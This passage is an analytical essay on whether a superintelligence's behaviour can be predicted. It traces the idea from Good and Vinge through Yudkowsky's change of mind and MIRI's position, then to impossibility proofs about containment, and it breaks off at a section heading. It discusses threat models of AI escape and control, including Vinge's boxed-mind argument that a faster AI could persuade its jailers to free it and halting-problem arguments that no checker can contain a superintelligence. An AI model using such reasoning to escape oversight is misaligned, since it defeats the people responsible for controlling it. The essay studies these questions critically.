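# Whether humans can predict the behaviour of a superintelligence, and how MIRI's research depends on the answer

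## The question, and how MIRI came to its answer

A superintelligence is an AI that substantially outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work, including science, planning and persuasion. People have argued since the 1960s about how much anyone could know about such a system before it existed. Some writers hold that we could not understand a mind greater than ours. Others agree that nobody could foresee its exact moves, but think people can predict its success, some of its methods and perhaps its goals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, has done more than any other group to build on this second view. Its mathematics and its later warnings about human extinction both depend on that view.

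### Four meanings of "predict"

Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "predict". Suppose a woman locks herself out of her flat and calls a locksmith. She can't say which pick he will use first or how far he will turn it. That would be action prediction, which means naming the steps an agent will take. But she is fairly sure that the door will be open within half an hour. This is outcome prediction, which means saying what state of affairs an agent will bring about, without saying how. She can also rule out some actions, such as driving his van through the wall. And if he explains that he keeps a slight turning pressure on the cylinder while he lifts the pins one at a time, she will understand his reasons, although she would not have thought of the method herself.

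Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. She could predict that the door would open before hearing any explanation, and even with the explanation she can't predict which pin will stick first in this lock. Her prediction also depends on what she believes about the man. If he is a burglar, the door will still open, but most of what she expected to happen afterwards will be wrong.

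Ruling things out can rest on different grounds. One is how narrow a system is. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI for which the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote much of the material, gives the example of a novice playing a top chess program. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. That confidence depends on the program being narrow, so it doesn't carry over to a system that acts freely in the world. The other ground is the number of possibilities. *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the forecast that aliens, if we meet them, will have no sense of humour. This rules out very little, since minds with humour are a small part of the space of possible minds, and it sounds daring only because every mind we know has a sense of humour. Yudkowsky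 calls such a claim an antiprediction. It is easy to make, but it leaves open almost everything one would want to know about the aliens.

### Good, Campbell and Vinge

The British mathematician I. J. Good was the first to state the subject clearly. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

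Good thought he understood the first of these machines better than the later ones. He expected the first to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he thought a theory of his own would partly explain its behaviour. The theory adapted the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that groups of brain cells act together as units of thought. Ultraintelligent machines would design the later machines, and Good asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He was still willing to say what the later machines would bring about, even though he had given up on understanding how they would work.

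Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, ran into the problem while writing science fiction. His early story "Bookworm, Run!" is about a chimpanzee with artificially boosted intelligence. He never wrote the important sequel, which would have been about the first amplified human. In a passage from his collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, which Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* reprints, Vinge recalls that he once tried something similar and sent it to the magazine editor John Campbell, whose rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge thought the problem extended beyond fiction. He wrote that when people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach "a kind of singularity" where extrapolation breaks down, and the world will pass beyond our understanding.

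Campbell's objection was narrower than the lesson Vinge drew from it. A novelist has to supply what the character thinks and does in every scene, which is a demanding form of action prediction. A writer who can't predict each action might still know how the story ends.

Vinge gave the idea its best-known form at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and argued that we would then have to discard our old models. He wrote that science-fiction writers, whose job was to tell specific stories about what technology might do, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", now a well-known phrase. Their most careful extrapolations now led to something unknowable in the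 near future. Vinge had "only analogies" to offer for what would happen a month or two after the singularity, chiefly the rise of humankind.

He also distinguished between weak and strong superhumanity, which later summaries of his view tend to omit. He called a humanlike mind that merely runs faster weakly superhuman. Strong superhumanity would be a difference in kind, and he doubted that speed alone could produce it, since a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never arrive at a single human insight. He thought that speculation about the world after the singularity should start from the strong kind. His case for opacity is also strongest for that kind, because one could in principle follow a merely fast thinker by slowing down a recording of its thoughts.

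Yet Vinge forecast a fair amount himself in the paper that describes the opaque wall. He wrote that a machine of Good's sort would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, and that human extinction was one possible result. He also argued that locking the machine up would not work. He asked readers to imagine themselves shut in at home, with masters outside who think a million times more slowly. Over years of his own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge doesn't say what the advice would be, and his argument doesn't depend on it, because he is making an outcome prediction about a mind faster than ours.

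### Three schools of singularity

The word "singularity" had acquired so many meanings that Yudkowsky (2007), writing for MIRI's blog, sorted them into three schools. He gave each a modest core claim and a stronger one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the future will bring more of it than our intuitions, which are linear, lead us to expect. | Change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so one can date new technologies, including AI, with fair precision. | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
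| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past. | To know what a superhuman mind would do, you would have to be at least as smart. The future after its arrival is therefore absolutely unpredictable. | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a feedback loop. | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process runs up to superintelligence before it meets physical limits. | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

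Yudkowsky credited Vinge with coining the term "singularity". Vinge had pointed to an earlier use by the mathematician John von Neumann, though he thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress.

The core claims support one another, and a person could hold all three, but the strong claims conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. On the strong event horizon claim, this forecast fails because it requires outguessing a superhuman mind. On the strong intelligence explosion claim, it fails because progress outpaces the old curve once the minds doing the research run at the speed of transistors. These two strong claims also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky did not spell out how. The prediction that a runaway process will produce minds orders of magnitude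 more powerful than ours is itself a forecast about what happens after the point where Vinge said prediction fails.

The strong event horizon claim also jumps from a premise about actions to a conclusion about the whole future. The premise is that you could predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, only if you played at its level. *Event horizon thesis*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, replies that anyone who could predict a superintelligence's goals could also predict that it would probably achieve them, by whatever method. But it is far from clear how anyone would come to know the goals.

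### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky aligned himself with Good in 2007, but he had started out agreeing with Vinge. In *Sites* (1996), a mailing-list message he sent at seventeen, he announced an essay meant to drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human" and to explain why discussing life after the singularity was futile. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he described how he had come to write that essay. He had borrowed *True Names* from a library and reached Vinge's sentence about the world passing beyond our understanding. His first thought was "Yes, he's right", and his next was that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

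That same year the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate on Vinge's idea. He invited 34 people to comment, and thirteen did (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Several of them doubted that the wall was as opaque as Vinge claimed, but Yudkowsky, who was also among the thirteen, did not. He wrote that the singularity would happen and that nobody could avoid it. To the question of what life would be like afterwards, he answered "Mu", a word from Zen Buddhism that rejects a question instead of answering it. He argued that people picture that life using their default assumptions, which come from evolution, everyday physics and the game theory of mortals, and that none of these would survive.

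He did, however, say plainly that the singularity was a good thing. He thought the new minds would be better than humans at working out the ultimate good, more likely to be motivated by it and better able to bring it about. If he had to choose between them and humanity, he would side with them. He acknowledged that his argument assumed that questions of morality are questions of truth.

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, a longer piece that grew out of the same debate, put numbers on this confidence. He thought it nearly certain that, in a superintelligence, goals with a rational justification would win out over arbitrary goals set by programmers. He gave an 85 per cent chance that they were bound to win beyond some level of intelligence. He could not say what the winning goals would be, and admitted he hadn't "the vaguest idea" whether they would include any regard for humans.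 He was sure that humans could not comprehend the inner workings of such minds. But he was inclined to bet that their behaviour, as humans would see it, might follow a few simple rules, because humanity's fate seemed to depend on a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the new minds need atoms for anything and whether they consider humans valuable. If they need atoms and place no value on humans, he wrote, "we're dead". So even when his view was closest to Vinge's, Yudkowsky distinguished between understanding how a mind works and predicting its effects.

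Yudkowsky's practical aims changed first. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out the design features that would make an AI benevolent, and analysed which differences between AI and human psychology depend on the designers' decisions. That project makes sense only if the designers' choices have some foreseeable effect on what the finished mind does. By 2008 he had stopped writing that it was futile to discuss life after the singularity, and had taken up a research problem instead. *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes his life's work as the study of situations in which, "not knowing the actions, we can justifiably know the consequence".

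Yudkowsky has written about the change at length, mostly as a story about ethics. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008) reconstructs the reasoning of his younger self, whom he calls Eliezer1997. Eliezer1997 reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome has a utility of zero, so that possibility drops out of any calculation about what to do, and one may act as if life has a meaning. Humans have failed to agree on what that meaning is, so the problem is probably too hard for them, and they need a superintelligence to solve it. The older Yudkowsky finds many errors in this argument. For instance, the possibility would drop out equally well if every outcome had a utility of 100. The deeper mistake, by his account, was to think of "should" as a force that binds any mind able to derive it, and to assume without noticing that whatever compelled an arbitrary mind would be what humans mean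 by "right".

Eliezer1997 had also decided that the problem of morality was beyond human concepts. Yudkowsky later concluded that confusion is a fact about the confused person, not the world, and that any black box left unopened could contain a trap.

The essay does not mention the event horizon, so the connection between his two changes of mind is an inference, though a small one. If every sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is good and do it, as Yudkowsky had believed, nobody needed to predict what a superintelligence would do. Once he gave up that belief, it followed that builders could give a superintelligence the wrong goals, so they would need to know what their design would lead to before switching it on. He came to this view gradually. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, says that in 2001, when he had already noticed the problem of making an AI friendly,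 he still did not say "Stop". He thinks this was mostly because he flinched from giving up the claim that he was ready to start coding.

### What MIRI assumes

Yudkowsky and his co-founders set up MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. For years it mainly did mathematical research on how one could justifiably trust a mind more capable than one's own, and it has since turned to policy. *The Problem* (2024) sets out MIRI's current position, which is that superintelligent AI, defined as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, is very likely to pursue goals and very likely to pursue the wrong ones. If researchers build it with anything like today's methods, MIRI argues, the expected outcome is human extinction. MIRI makes these predictions without predicting the AI's specific actions. They rest on an assumption, stated on Arbital, that as a program becomes more intelligent,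 we become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of where they will lead. On this view, people can know some features of an advanced AI before it exists.

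## Whether a greater mind must be beyond human understanding

Vinge defended his opaque wall by comparing people with animals. In a 2008 interview in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he said that a goldfish "could not understand what we are doing here this afternoon", and he thought we would understand anything smarter than ourselves just as little. He had used the goldfish comparison since the 1990s. It is easily confused with another animal comparison in his 1993 essay, which was about speed. Animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection works, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try things out in their heads. Vinge expected superhuman minds to gain a further advantage of the same sort. If events only happened too fast for us, we could still understand them afterwards, but Vinge used the goldfish to claim that we never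 would.

Set out in steps, the argument is short:

1. A goldfish cannot understand what people do, however long it watches.
2. A superhuman mind would stand to people as people stand to goldfish.
3. So people could not understand what a superhuman mind does.

The doubtful step in the argument is the comparison with goldfish. A superhuman mind would be more intelligent than we are, as we are more intelligent than goldfish. But that would put it beyond our understanding only if understanding depends on a single ranking of intelligence, so that no creature can understand another far enough above it.

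Hanson rejected this assumption in his contribution to the 1998 symposium on Vinge's idea. In his view, goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem unable to think abstractly about anything, and how far we are above them on a scale of intelligence has little to do with it. If that distance were the reason, a goldfish should understand other goldfish and lesser animals such as pond snails, but nothing suggests that it does.

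Hanson argued that humans are sharply different from other animals, and he thought general language was what set our ancestors apart. The best theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, from far more restricted ones. How well an abstract thinker understands another mind depends mostly on how much the thinker knows about minds in general. A group can handle what is too complex for one person, since people already run systems that none of them understands as a whole. Hanson allowed that the most capable new minds might make sense only in terms of concepts that nobody had yet developed, but he saw little reason to think that people couldn't develop those concepts or learn them from someone who had.

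This is a good answer to the ranking, but even if one threshold separates us from goldfish, there could be another above us. Vinge meant roughly this when he called strong superhumanity a difference in kind. To rule it out, we need a reason to think that the threshold our ancestors crossed was the last.

### Universal computers and universal explainers

The theory of computation offers a possible reason. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a fixed list of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. The mathematician Alan Turing showed in 1936 that one such machine can imitate any other if its tape contains a description of that machine. A patient person with a pencil and enough paper can do the same.

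Damien Sullivan, another contributor to the symposium, concluded that greater minds would differ from ours in speed and memory, as a Pentium differs from an older processor. He had seen no evidence of a mind that differed from ours in kind, as a computer differs from a wristwatch. He imagined a newborn superintelligence to which every theorem in our textbooks was as obvious as counting is to us. It could quickly reach truths that no human had reached, but a broad-minded human with enough time might still be able to follow it there. Sullivan called this a very vague thesis and said he might never find out if it was wrong.

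The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes the argument more precisely in *The Singularity Is Far*, a blog post about Ray Kurzweil's forecasts. He has "real trouble" with the notion that future AIs would be no more comprehensible to us than we are to dogs, and he draws a comparison with computers. A finite automaton, such as the controller of a simple lift, has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It can't check whether an arbitrarily long formula has as many closing brackets as opening ones, because it would have to keep count, which a Turing machine can do. Above a certain threshold, however, every machine can simulate every other, though some are slower, so it would be a mistake to expect further machines that surpass Turing machines as Turing machines surpass finite automata. Nobody has proved that this limit applies to every possible physical device, but nobody has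 found a device that exceeds it. Aaronson concludes that if the minds of the future are merely faster than ours, we could still understand their history "by playing it in extreme slow motion".

The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). The LessWrong post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces the main passages. Deutsch is answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. If we lack only speed and memory, Deutsch replies, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If we lack something that no automation could supply, then Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable. Deutsch calls that claim "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural" and says that if we were willing to believe in a realm only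 superhumans could explain, we need never have given up the Greek gods.

Deutsch infers that humans can explain anything that anyone can explain. He also guesses that every true AI would be a person in this sense, a general-purpose explainer, because he knows of no plausible argument that a mind could have some of the abilities involved without the others. A superintelligence would then be a person who thinks faster and remembers more than we do, but has no kind of explanatory ability that we lack.

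### What more time and paper can supply

Replaying a faster mind's thoughts in slow motion may take too long to help people understand it. Aaronson gives the example of a human who thinks ten thousand times as fast as the rest of us. Someone who spent eighty years doing nothing but replaying that person's thoughts at ordinary speed would get through about three days of them. Vinge's imaginary prisoner thinks a million times faster than his jailers, so eighty years of replay would cover about 42 minutes of his thinking. A large team could divide up the recording, but each member would follow only a fragment of it.

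Knowing that a task is computable also doesn't help much in judging whether a person could do it in practice. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that computable problems can be arbitrarily hard, a result Aaronson recalls in his introduction to *Juris Hartmanis (1928-2022)* (Williams, 2022), an obituary on Aaronson's blog. For any limit on the number of steps a computer may take on a problem of a given size, there is some problem that a computer could solve eventually but not within that limit. So some calculations that a person with a pencil could carry out "in principle" would take longer than the sun will last.

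These facts weaken the universality argument less than they seem to. A superintelligence has to finish its own thinking, so anything it has worked out took a limited number of steps. And people seldom need to repeat a search to understand its result. The customer in the last section could follow the locksmith's explanation in a minute without his years of practice. People could understand a superintelligence's conclusions in the same way only to the extent that those conclusions have short explanations, and neither Sullivan nor Aaronson gives a reason to think that they all would.

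Limited memory is a harder problem. Several readers of the LessWrong post objected that a true universal machine has unlimited memory and humans don't, so there must be ideas with too many parts for a person to hold in mind at once. Another reader answered that people can make more memory whenever they need it. That is true, but the added memory is outside their heads. One of the objectors connected this with John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules. His replies may be fluent, but he understands none of them. Similarly, someone could simulate a superintelligence by hand, get every symbol right, and still learn nothing about what it was thinking.

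The same reader also gave the example of himself in kindergarten, when he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, so no computing operation was beyond him. He would have had no idea why he was doing it, and he could not have worked out a rule again if he had forgotten it. He could therefore have computed without understanding, and people also understand many things about calculations that they will never carry out.

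In *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding*, whose title states the belief he wants scientists to give up, Rees (2014) makes a similar distinction between what is computable and what a mind can grasp. His example is the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate figure that a computer can draw from a very short set of instructions. Nobody given only the instructions could picture the result. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone can see the figure once a computer has drawn it. The example shows that people need tools, which Deutsch would accept. Rees makes a stronger point when he says that a computer able to solve the equations of quantum physics for every atom in a breaking wave would still not give us the kind of understanding we want, which requires concepts such as turbulence that somebody has to think of.

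Deutsch can accept most of this. As one of his defenders noted in the same discussion, he does not say that being able to compute everything is the same as being able to explain everything. But then the universality of computers can't settle whether people are universal explainers, so his case depends on the other half of his dilemma, the claim that a truth beyond human reach would be supernatural.

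The philosopher Colin McGinn had already described how that could be false. In 1989 he called a kind of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property. A monkey can grasp much that a rat cannot, and McGinn saw no reason to think humans could grasp everything. His main candidate for something beyond us was whatever feature of the brain produces consciousness. We observe our experiences only through introspection and the brain only through the senses, and he argued that neither could lead us to the link between them. He did not think the link was magical, and a mind that formed concepts differently might find it simple.

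If McGinn is right that a fact can have a natural explanation that is unavailable to us, Deutsch's dilemma fails. More speed and more paper would not supply the concept we lack, because they only let us do more with the concepts we already have.

It is hard to tell whether the human mind is closed to anything that matters. Nobody can give an uncontroversial example, since a person who could state the missing idea would have grasped it. Another reader of the LessWrong post wrote that the most anyone could notice is confusion. People have also used mathematics to acquire concepts of things they can neither perceive nor introspect, such as the curvature of space and time. The limits of our ability to form concepts are therefore unclear, and McGinn's argument about consciousness may underrate that ability. Cases in which people have learned new ideas from stronger machines, as some board game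 players have, are more directly relevant than anything in this debate.

The science journalist John Horgan thinks we can already see the limits of human understanding. In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, he argues that natural selection designed us to reproduce, not to understand black holes. That argument isn't enough by itself, because people have learned a good deal about black holes anyway. His other evidence is that physicists accept quantum mechanics because it works, not because it makes sense, and that most of them don't understand it. Deutsch disagrees and says it makes perfect sense to him. If Horgan is right, quantum mechanics is a case in which people predict something very well without understanding it. The theory predicts the results of experiments with extraordinary accuracy, and engineers have used it to build lasers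 and semiconductors.

### Predicting a mind one cannot understand

In his contribution to the symposium, the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three claims that are often combined in the word "singularity": that progress becomes almost vertical, that superintelligence arrives, and that what follows is unpredictable. He doubted that the third followed from the others. The third claim is very strong, since it means that knowledge of the world after superintelligence is impossible, not merely scarce. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make things turn out well, because they could not tell what effect their efforts would have. This doesn't show that the claim is false, but one well-founded prediction would, and Bostrom offered several.

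Bostrom expected a superintelligence to start colonising space in a sphere that grew at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that if several independent agents were competing, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable, though he suspected there might be only one. His most ambitious prediction was based on values. He argued that advanced technology would give a superintelligence great power to make the world fit its wishes, and that its creators could influence those wishes. One could therefore list the values that the most influential people were likely to hold when the first superintelligence appeared, and work out which state of the world would best satisfy each. Bostrom expected history to settle into one of these states.

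He made the large assumption that the builders would pass on their values unless they made a serious mistake. Without it, the list of possible tracks becomes very long. One odd example he gave was a superintelligence whose only goal was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. He found nothing implausible about such a mind except that he couldn't see why anybody would choose to build it. The example still supports his point, because a reader who knew the goal could predict that the machine would make many park benches without understanding anything about how it thought.

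Bostrom thought the goldfish comparison did hold for what posthumans might experience. Suppose we knew that a superintelligence was going to fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible. We might be unable to calculate which arrangement of matter would do it, so our forecast would lack detail. We might also be unable to imagine what such intense bliss was like, and in that respect posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. But we don't need to know what it is like to be something in order to predict its behaviour.

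Hal Finney, a programmer who joined the email discussion after the symposium, found the same thing even among insects. Butterflies don't understand people, but their working model of the world includes a rule to flee from large animals, which applies to humans fairly well. Lice and cockroaches have thrived alongside us for thousands of years with models no better than that. So Finney thought we might draw some simple and correct conclusions about superintelligences while having no idea of their mental lives. He did not discuss the fact that a butterfly can be good at dodging people and still have no defence against a farmer who ploughs up the meadow. Insects predict the parts of our behaviour that their ancestors survived, but humans have no ancestral experience of surviving a superintelligence.

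The physicist Michael Nielsen approached prediction by asking what could be ruled out. He pointed out that predicting usually just means giving some futures a higher probability than others, as people did before the 1996 American presidential election, when they could see that Bill Clinton would probably beat Bob Dole. The laws of physics already exclude some futures. Special relativity implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, which is one of several reasons to think no machine will ever signal that fast. In 1982 two groups of researchers showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They used only elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so people can learn about the limits of future technology without waiting for new physics. Mathematics adds further limits. Nielsen's example was Succinct Circuit Value,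 the problem of working out the output of a gigantic circuit from a compressed description of it. The problem is solvable, but any ordinary computer would run out of time on the larger cases, whoever programmed it.

These exclusions are about as secure as predictions can be, but they have little to do with what most people want to know. A superintelligence that cannot send signals faster than light could still do almost anything to the inhabitants of one planet. Nielsen acknowledged that he was not sure anyone could say much about how political and economic institutions would develop, and noted that forecasters do this badly even for present-day society.

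Vinge conceded much in his reply. He had once suggested that after the singularity any goal might be attainable if humans could state it and measure its success objectively, but he agreed that Nielsen had produced clear goals that weren't attainable. He wrote that he did not have "any killer argument" against Hanson's view that a mind at the human level could understand higher ones in a general way. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he was ready to defend a milder one, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. In *Singularity*, a message to the email discussion, Hanson (1998) found this hard to object to. He was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, though Vinge still liked to use the word.

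Vinge had also begun to take seriously a less alien kind of superintelligence. Most of what goes on in a human mind is unconscious, and he imagined a creature whose conscious mind was no deeper than ours but could draw on a far more powerful unconscious. It would be much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. We could presumably talk to it and follow what it said, but it might be no better at explaining where its hunches came from than we are at explaining how we recognise a face.

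Hanson had complained that "unknowable" had become a mental block that stopped clever people from thinking past a certain point, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who told others not to try. Vinge answered that he liked to speculate about superhumans himself, and that if the transition was slow, it was "a matter of life and death" that people should do so. His answer fits the milder claim much better than the idea of a wall that nobody can see through.

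Ten years later, in the interview with Orban, Vinge still placed himself closer to the event horizon than most people, but he said the matter might be moot if humans became smarter too. He recalled the roboticist Hans Moravec telling him in 1982 that the transition would be intelligible to those who took part in it: "I intend to ride that curve". This would help Moravec only after his mind had been improved, and people have to use the minds they already have to decide whether to build a superintelligence.

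## Arguments that a smarter agent's actions cannot be predicted

People might be unable to predict what a superintelligence would do even if they could follow its reasoning afterwards. Vinge's law is the claim that you cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, because if you could, you would be as smart as it is. Several writers have tried to prove this law or something close to it, using the definition of superintelligence, the theory of computation or game theory.

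### A proof from the definition of superintelligence

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.
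5. So nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.

Yampolskiy's proof is about predicting actions, since he defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions a system will take, even if we know its final goals.

The contradiction works only if step 1 means that the person can predict every decision, so it proves only that she will miss at least one. She might still predict most of them, including all that matter. A superintelligence can outperform us overall while making many decisions exactly as we would. When a chess engine that no human can beat has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it. If someone asks a superintelligence to add two numbers, it will presumably give the same total as a schoolchild.

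A predictor can also know a decision in advance without having the skill that produced it. Suppose a beginner owns an exact copy of a chess program that always plays the same move in the same position. He can run the copy to find out what the original will do in any position, and then play the same moves himself, but he is still a beginner. One could fairly answer that the beginner and his copy together are as smart as the program. But then the law only means that a predictor needs comparable computing power, which a developer who tests a copy of a system before releasing it already has.

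Time makes a similar difference. A good player with a week to think may find the move that a stronger player finds in a minute. Most people would still call the stronger player smarter, so step 3 holds only if the predictor must work as fast as the agent and with the same tools.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, makes an exception for a small closed domain. He agrees that one can verify a fixed noughts-and-crosses program from its source code and that it is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". An attentive adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no program can be smarter than us at it. But equal skill isn't enough to predict the program's moves, because every opening move leads to a draw if both sides play well. Even a perfect player would have to read the code to know which square the program will take first.

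These cases also count against the 2019 paper's rule of thumb that a predictor's surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. Yampolskiy himself quotes Arbital's remark that an AI less competent than a human overall could still be unpredictable if it searched among options that people handle badly.

He also concedes that his result allows statistical prediction that does better than chance. In a later survey, *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), Brcic and Yampolskiy list the proof as less than rigorous because it relies on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence. They add that it does not rule out imperfect predictions precise enough to be useful, and ask how much predictability short of perfection would be sufficient.

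Yampolskiy's 2019 conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible doesn't follow from the proof. People can sometimes be sure that every action open to a system has a certain property without knowing which action it will take. For example, a bank can't predict who will use a cash machine tomorrow or how much they will take out, but it knows that the machine can't pay out more than it holds. It would take a different argument to show that nobody could be sure in this way that an AI is harmless.

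### Checking programs for harm

One argument is based on the halting problem in the theory of computation. Turing showed that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. The usual proof supposes that such a program exists. Someone could then write a second program that applies the first to a copy of its own code and does the opposite of what the first predicts, so the prediction is wrong.

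Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this result to a program that checks other programs for harm:

1. Suppose that a program called Harm can tell, for any program R and any input D, whether running R on D will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program called HaltHarm. It runs T on I and, if T ever stops, carries out a routine that harms people.
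3. T has no contact with the outside world while it runs, so it harms nobody. HaltHarm therefore does harm if and only if T stops.
4. By applying Harm to HaltHarm, one could find out whether T stops.
5. T and I could be anything, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Since no program can do that, Harm cannot exist.

To reach a conclusion about superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues add the assumption that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any Turing machine, take in a state of the world that could include any input to a Turing machine, and have at least one harmful routine available. They call such a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. They conclude that no algorithm can solve this containment problem in every case.

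The theorem correctly rules out a checker that always reaches a verdict and is right about every program. But there could still be a checker that approves only the programs it can prove harmless and blocks everything else. It would never let a harmful program through, though it would also block some harmless ones. It fails to meet the definition of containment only because the definition requires letting every harmless program run. However, such a checker might never approve a useful superintelligence.

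The halting problem also concerns programs that may run with no time limit. In principle, one could find out whether a program does harm in its first billion steps by running those steps in a perfect simulation of its surroundings. Nobody can build a perfect simulation of the world, but that is a practical obstacle unrelated to the theorem.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They note that the halting theorem doesn't stop people from predicting that some programs will halt, and that programmers deal with other unsolvable problems by accepting approximate answers. At best, they write, a harm checker's error rate would be arbitrarily small but never zero. *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a 2016 preprint by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, also points out that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war.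 People use their phones anyway, confident that this won't happen. It adds that the same confidence might not be justified for a superintelligence.

Jaime Sevilla and John Burden, replying for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), accept that no checker works for all programs, but observe that engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same point about calculators in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program behaves like a calculator, because a program might do so only if some Turing machine halts, but engineers still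 make reliable calculators.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the problem's difficulty with an example that now supports this reply. Among Turing machines with a given number of internal states that start on a blank tape and eventually stop, the busy beaver is the one that leaves the most marks on the tape. No program can identify the busy beavers of every size. The 2016 preprint reported that the best five-state machine known, found in 1989, stops after 47,176,870 steps. About forty others seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 a group of online volunteers completed a proof that no five-state machine runs longer than the 1989 one and then stops. The general problem remains unsolvable, but people have now solved this case, though it took them 35 years for machines with only five states.

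The disagreement is therefore about which kind of program a superintelligence would be. Sevilla and Burden say that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines and whose code is easier to verify. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less hopeful and put the burden of proof on the engineers. They think that any highly developed intelligence could probably simulate every Turing machine if it had somewhere to store intermediate results, as language models with external memory already can.

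However, HaltHarm is dangerous because its harmful act depends on the result of an arbitrary computation, and the ability to simulate any machine doesn't create that dependence. An accountant with a pencil and enough paper can also simulate any machine, but we don't need to solve the halting problem to know that she won't harm anyone when the simulated machine halts. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves note that the theorem doesn't apply to an AI whose harmful behaviour is independent of such computations. It is difficult to establish that independence for a real system. Sevilla and Burden's advice to write transparent code doesn't help much with today's strongest models, since developers train them on data rather than writing out their behaviour line by line.

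Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that people might not be able to tell when a superintelligence had arrived. They rely on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result about halting to other properties of what programs compute. Fox (2024) disputes this claim in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. He finds that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether one can decide if an arbitrary machine is intelligent, contained or moral, so deciding such things need not be logically impossible. He also argues that a superintelligence almost certainly couldn't solve the halting problem, since the limits of Turing machines would apply to it too.

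### An agent that could predict itself

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wanted an argument that applies to each highly intelligent system separately, so that the reply about particular programs would not work. Theirs begins with deliberation, the weighing of reasons for and against an action or a belief:

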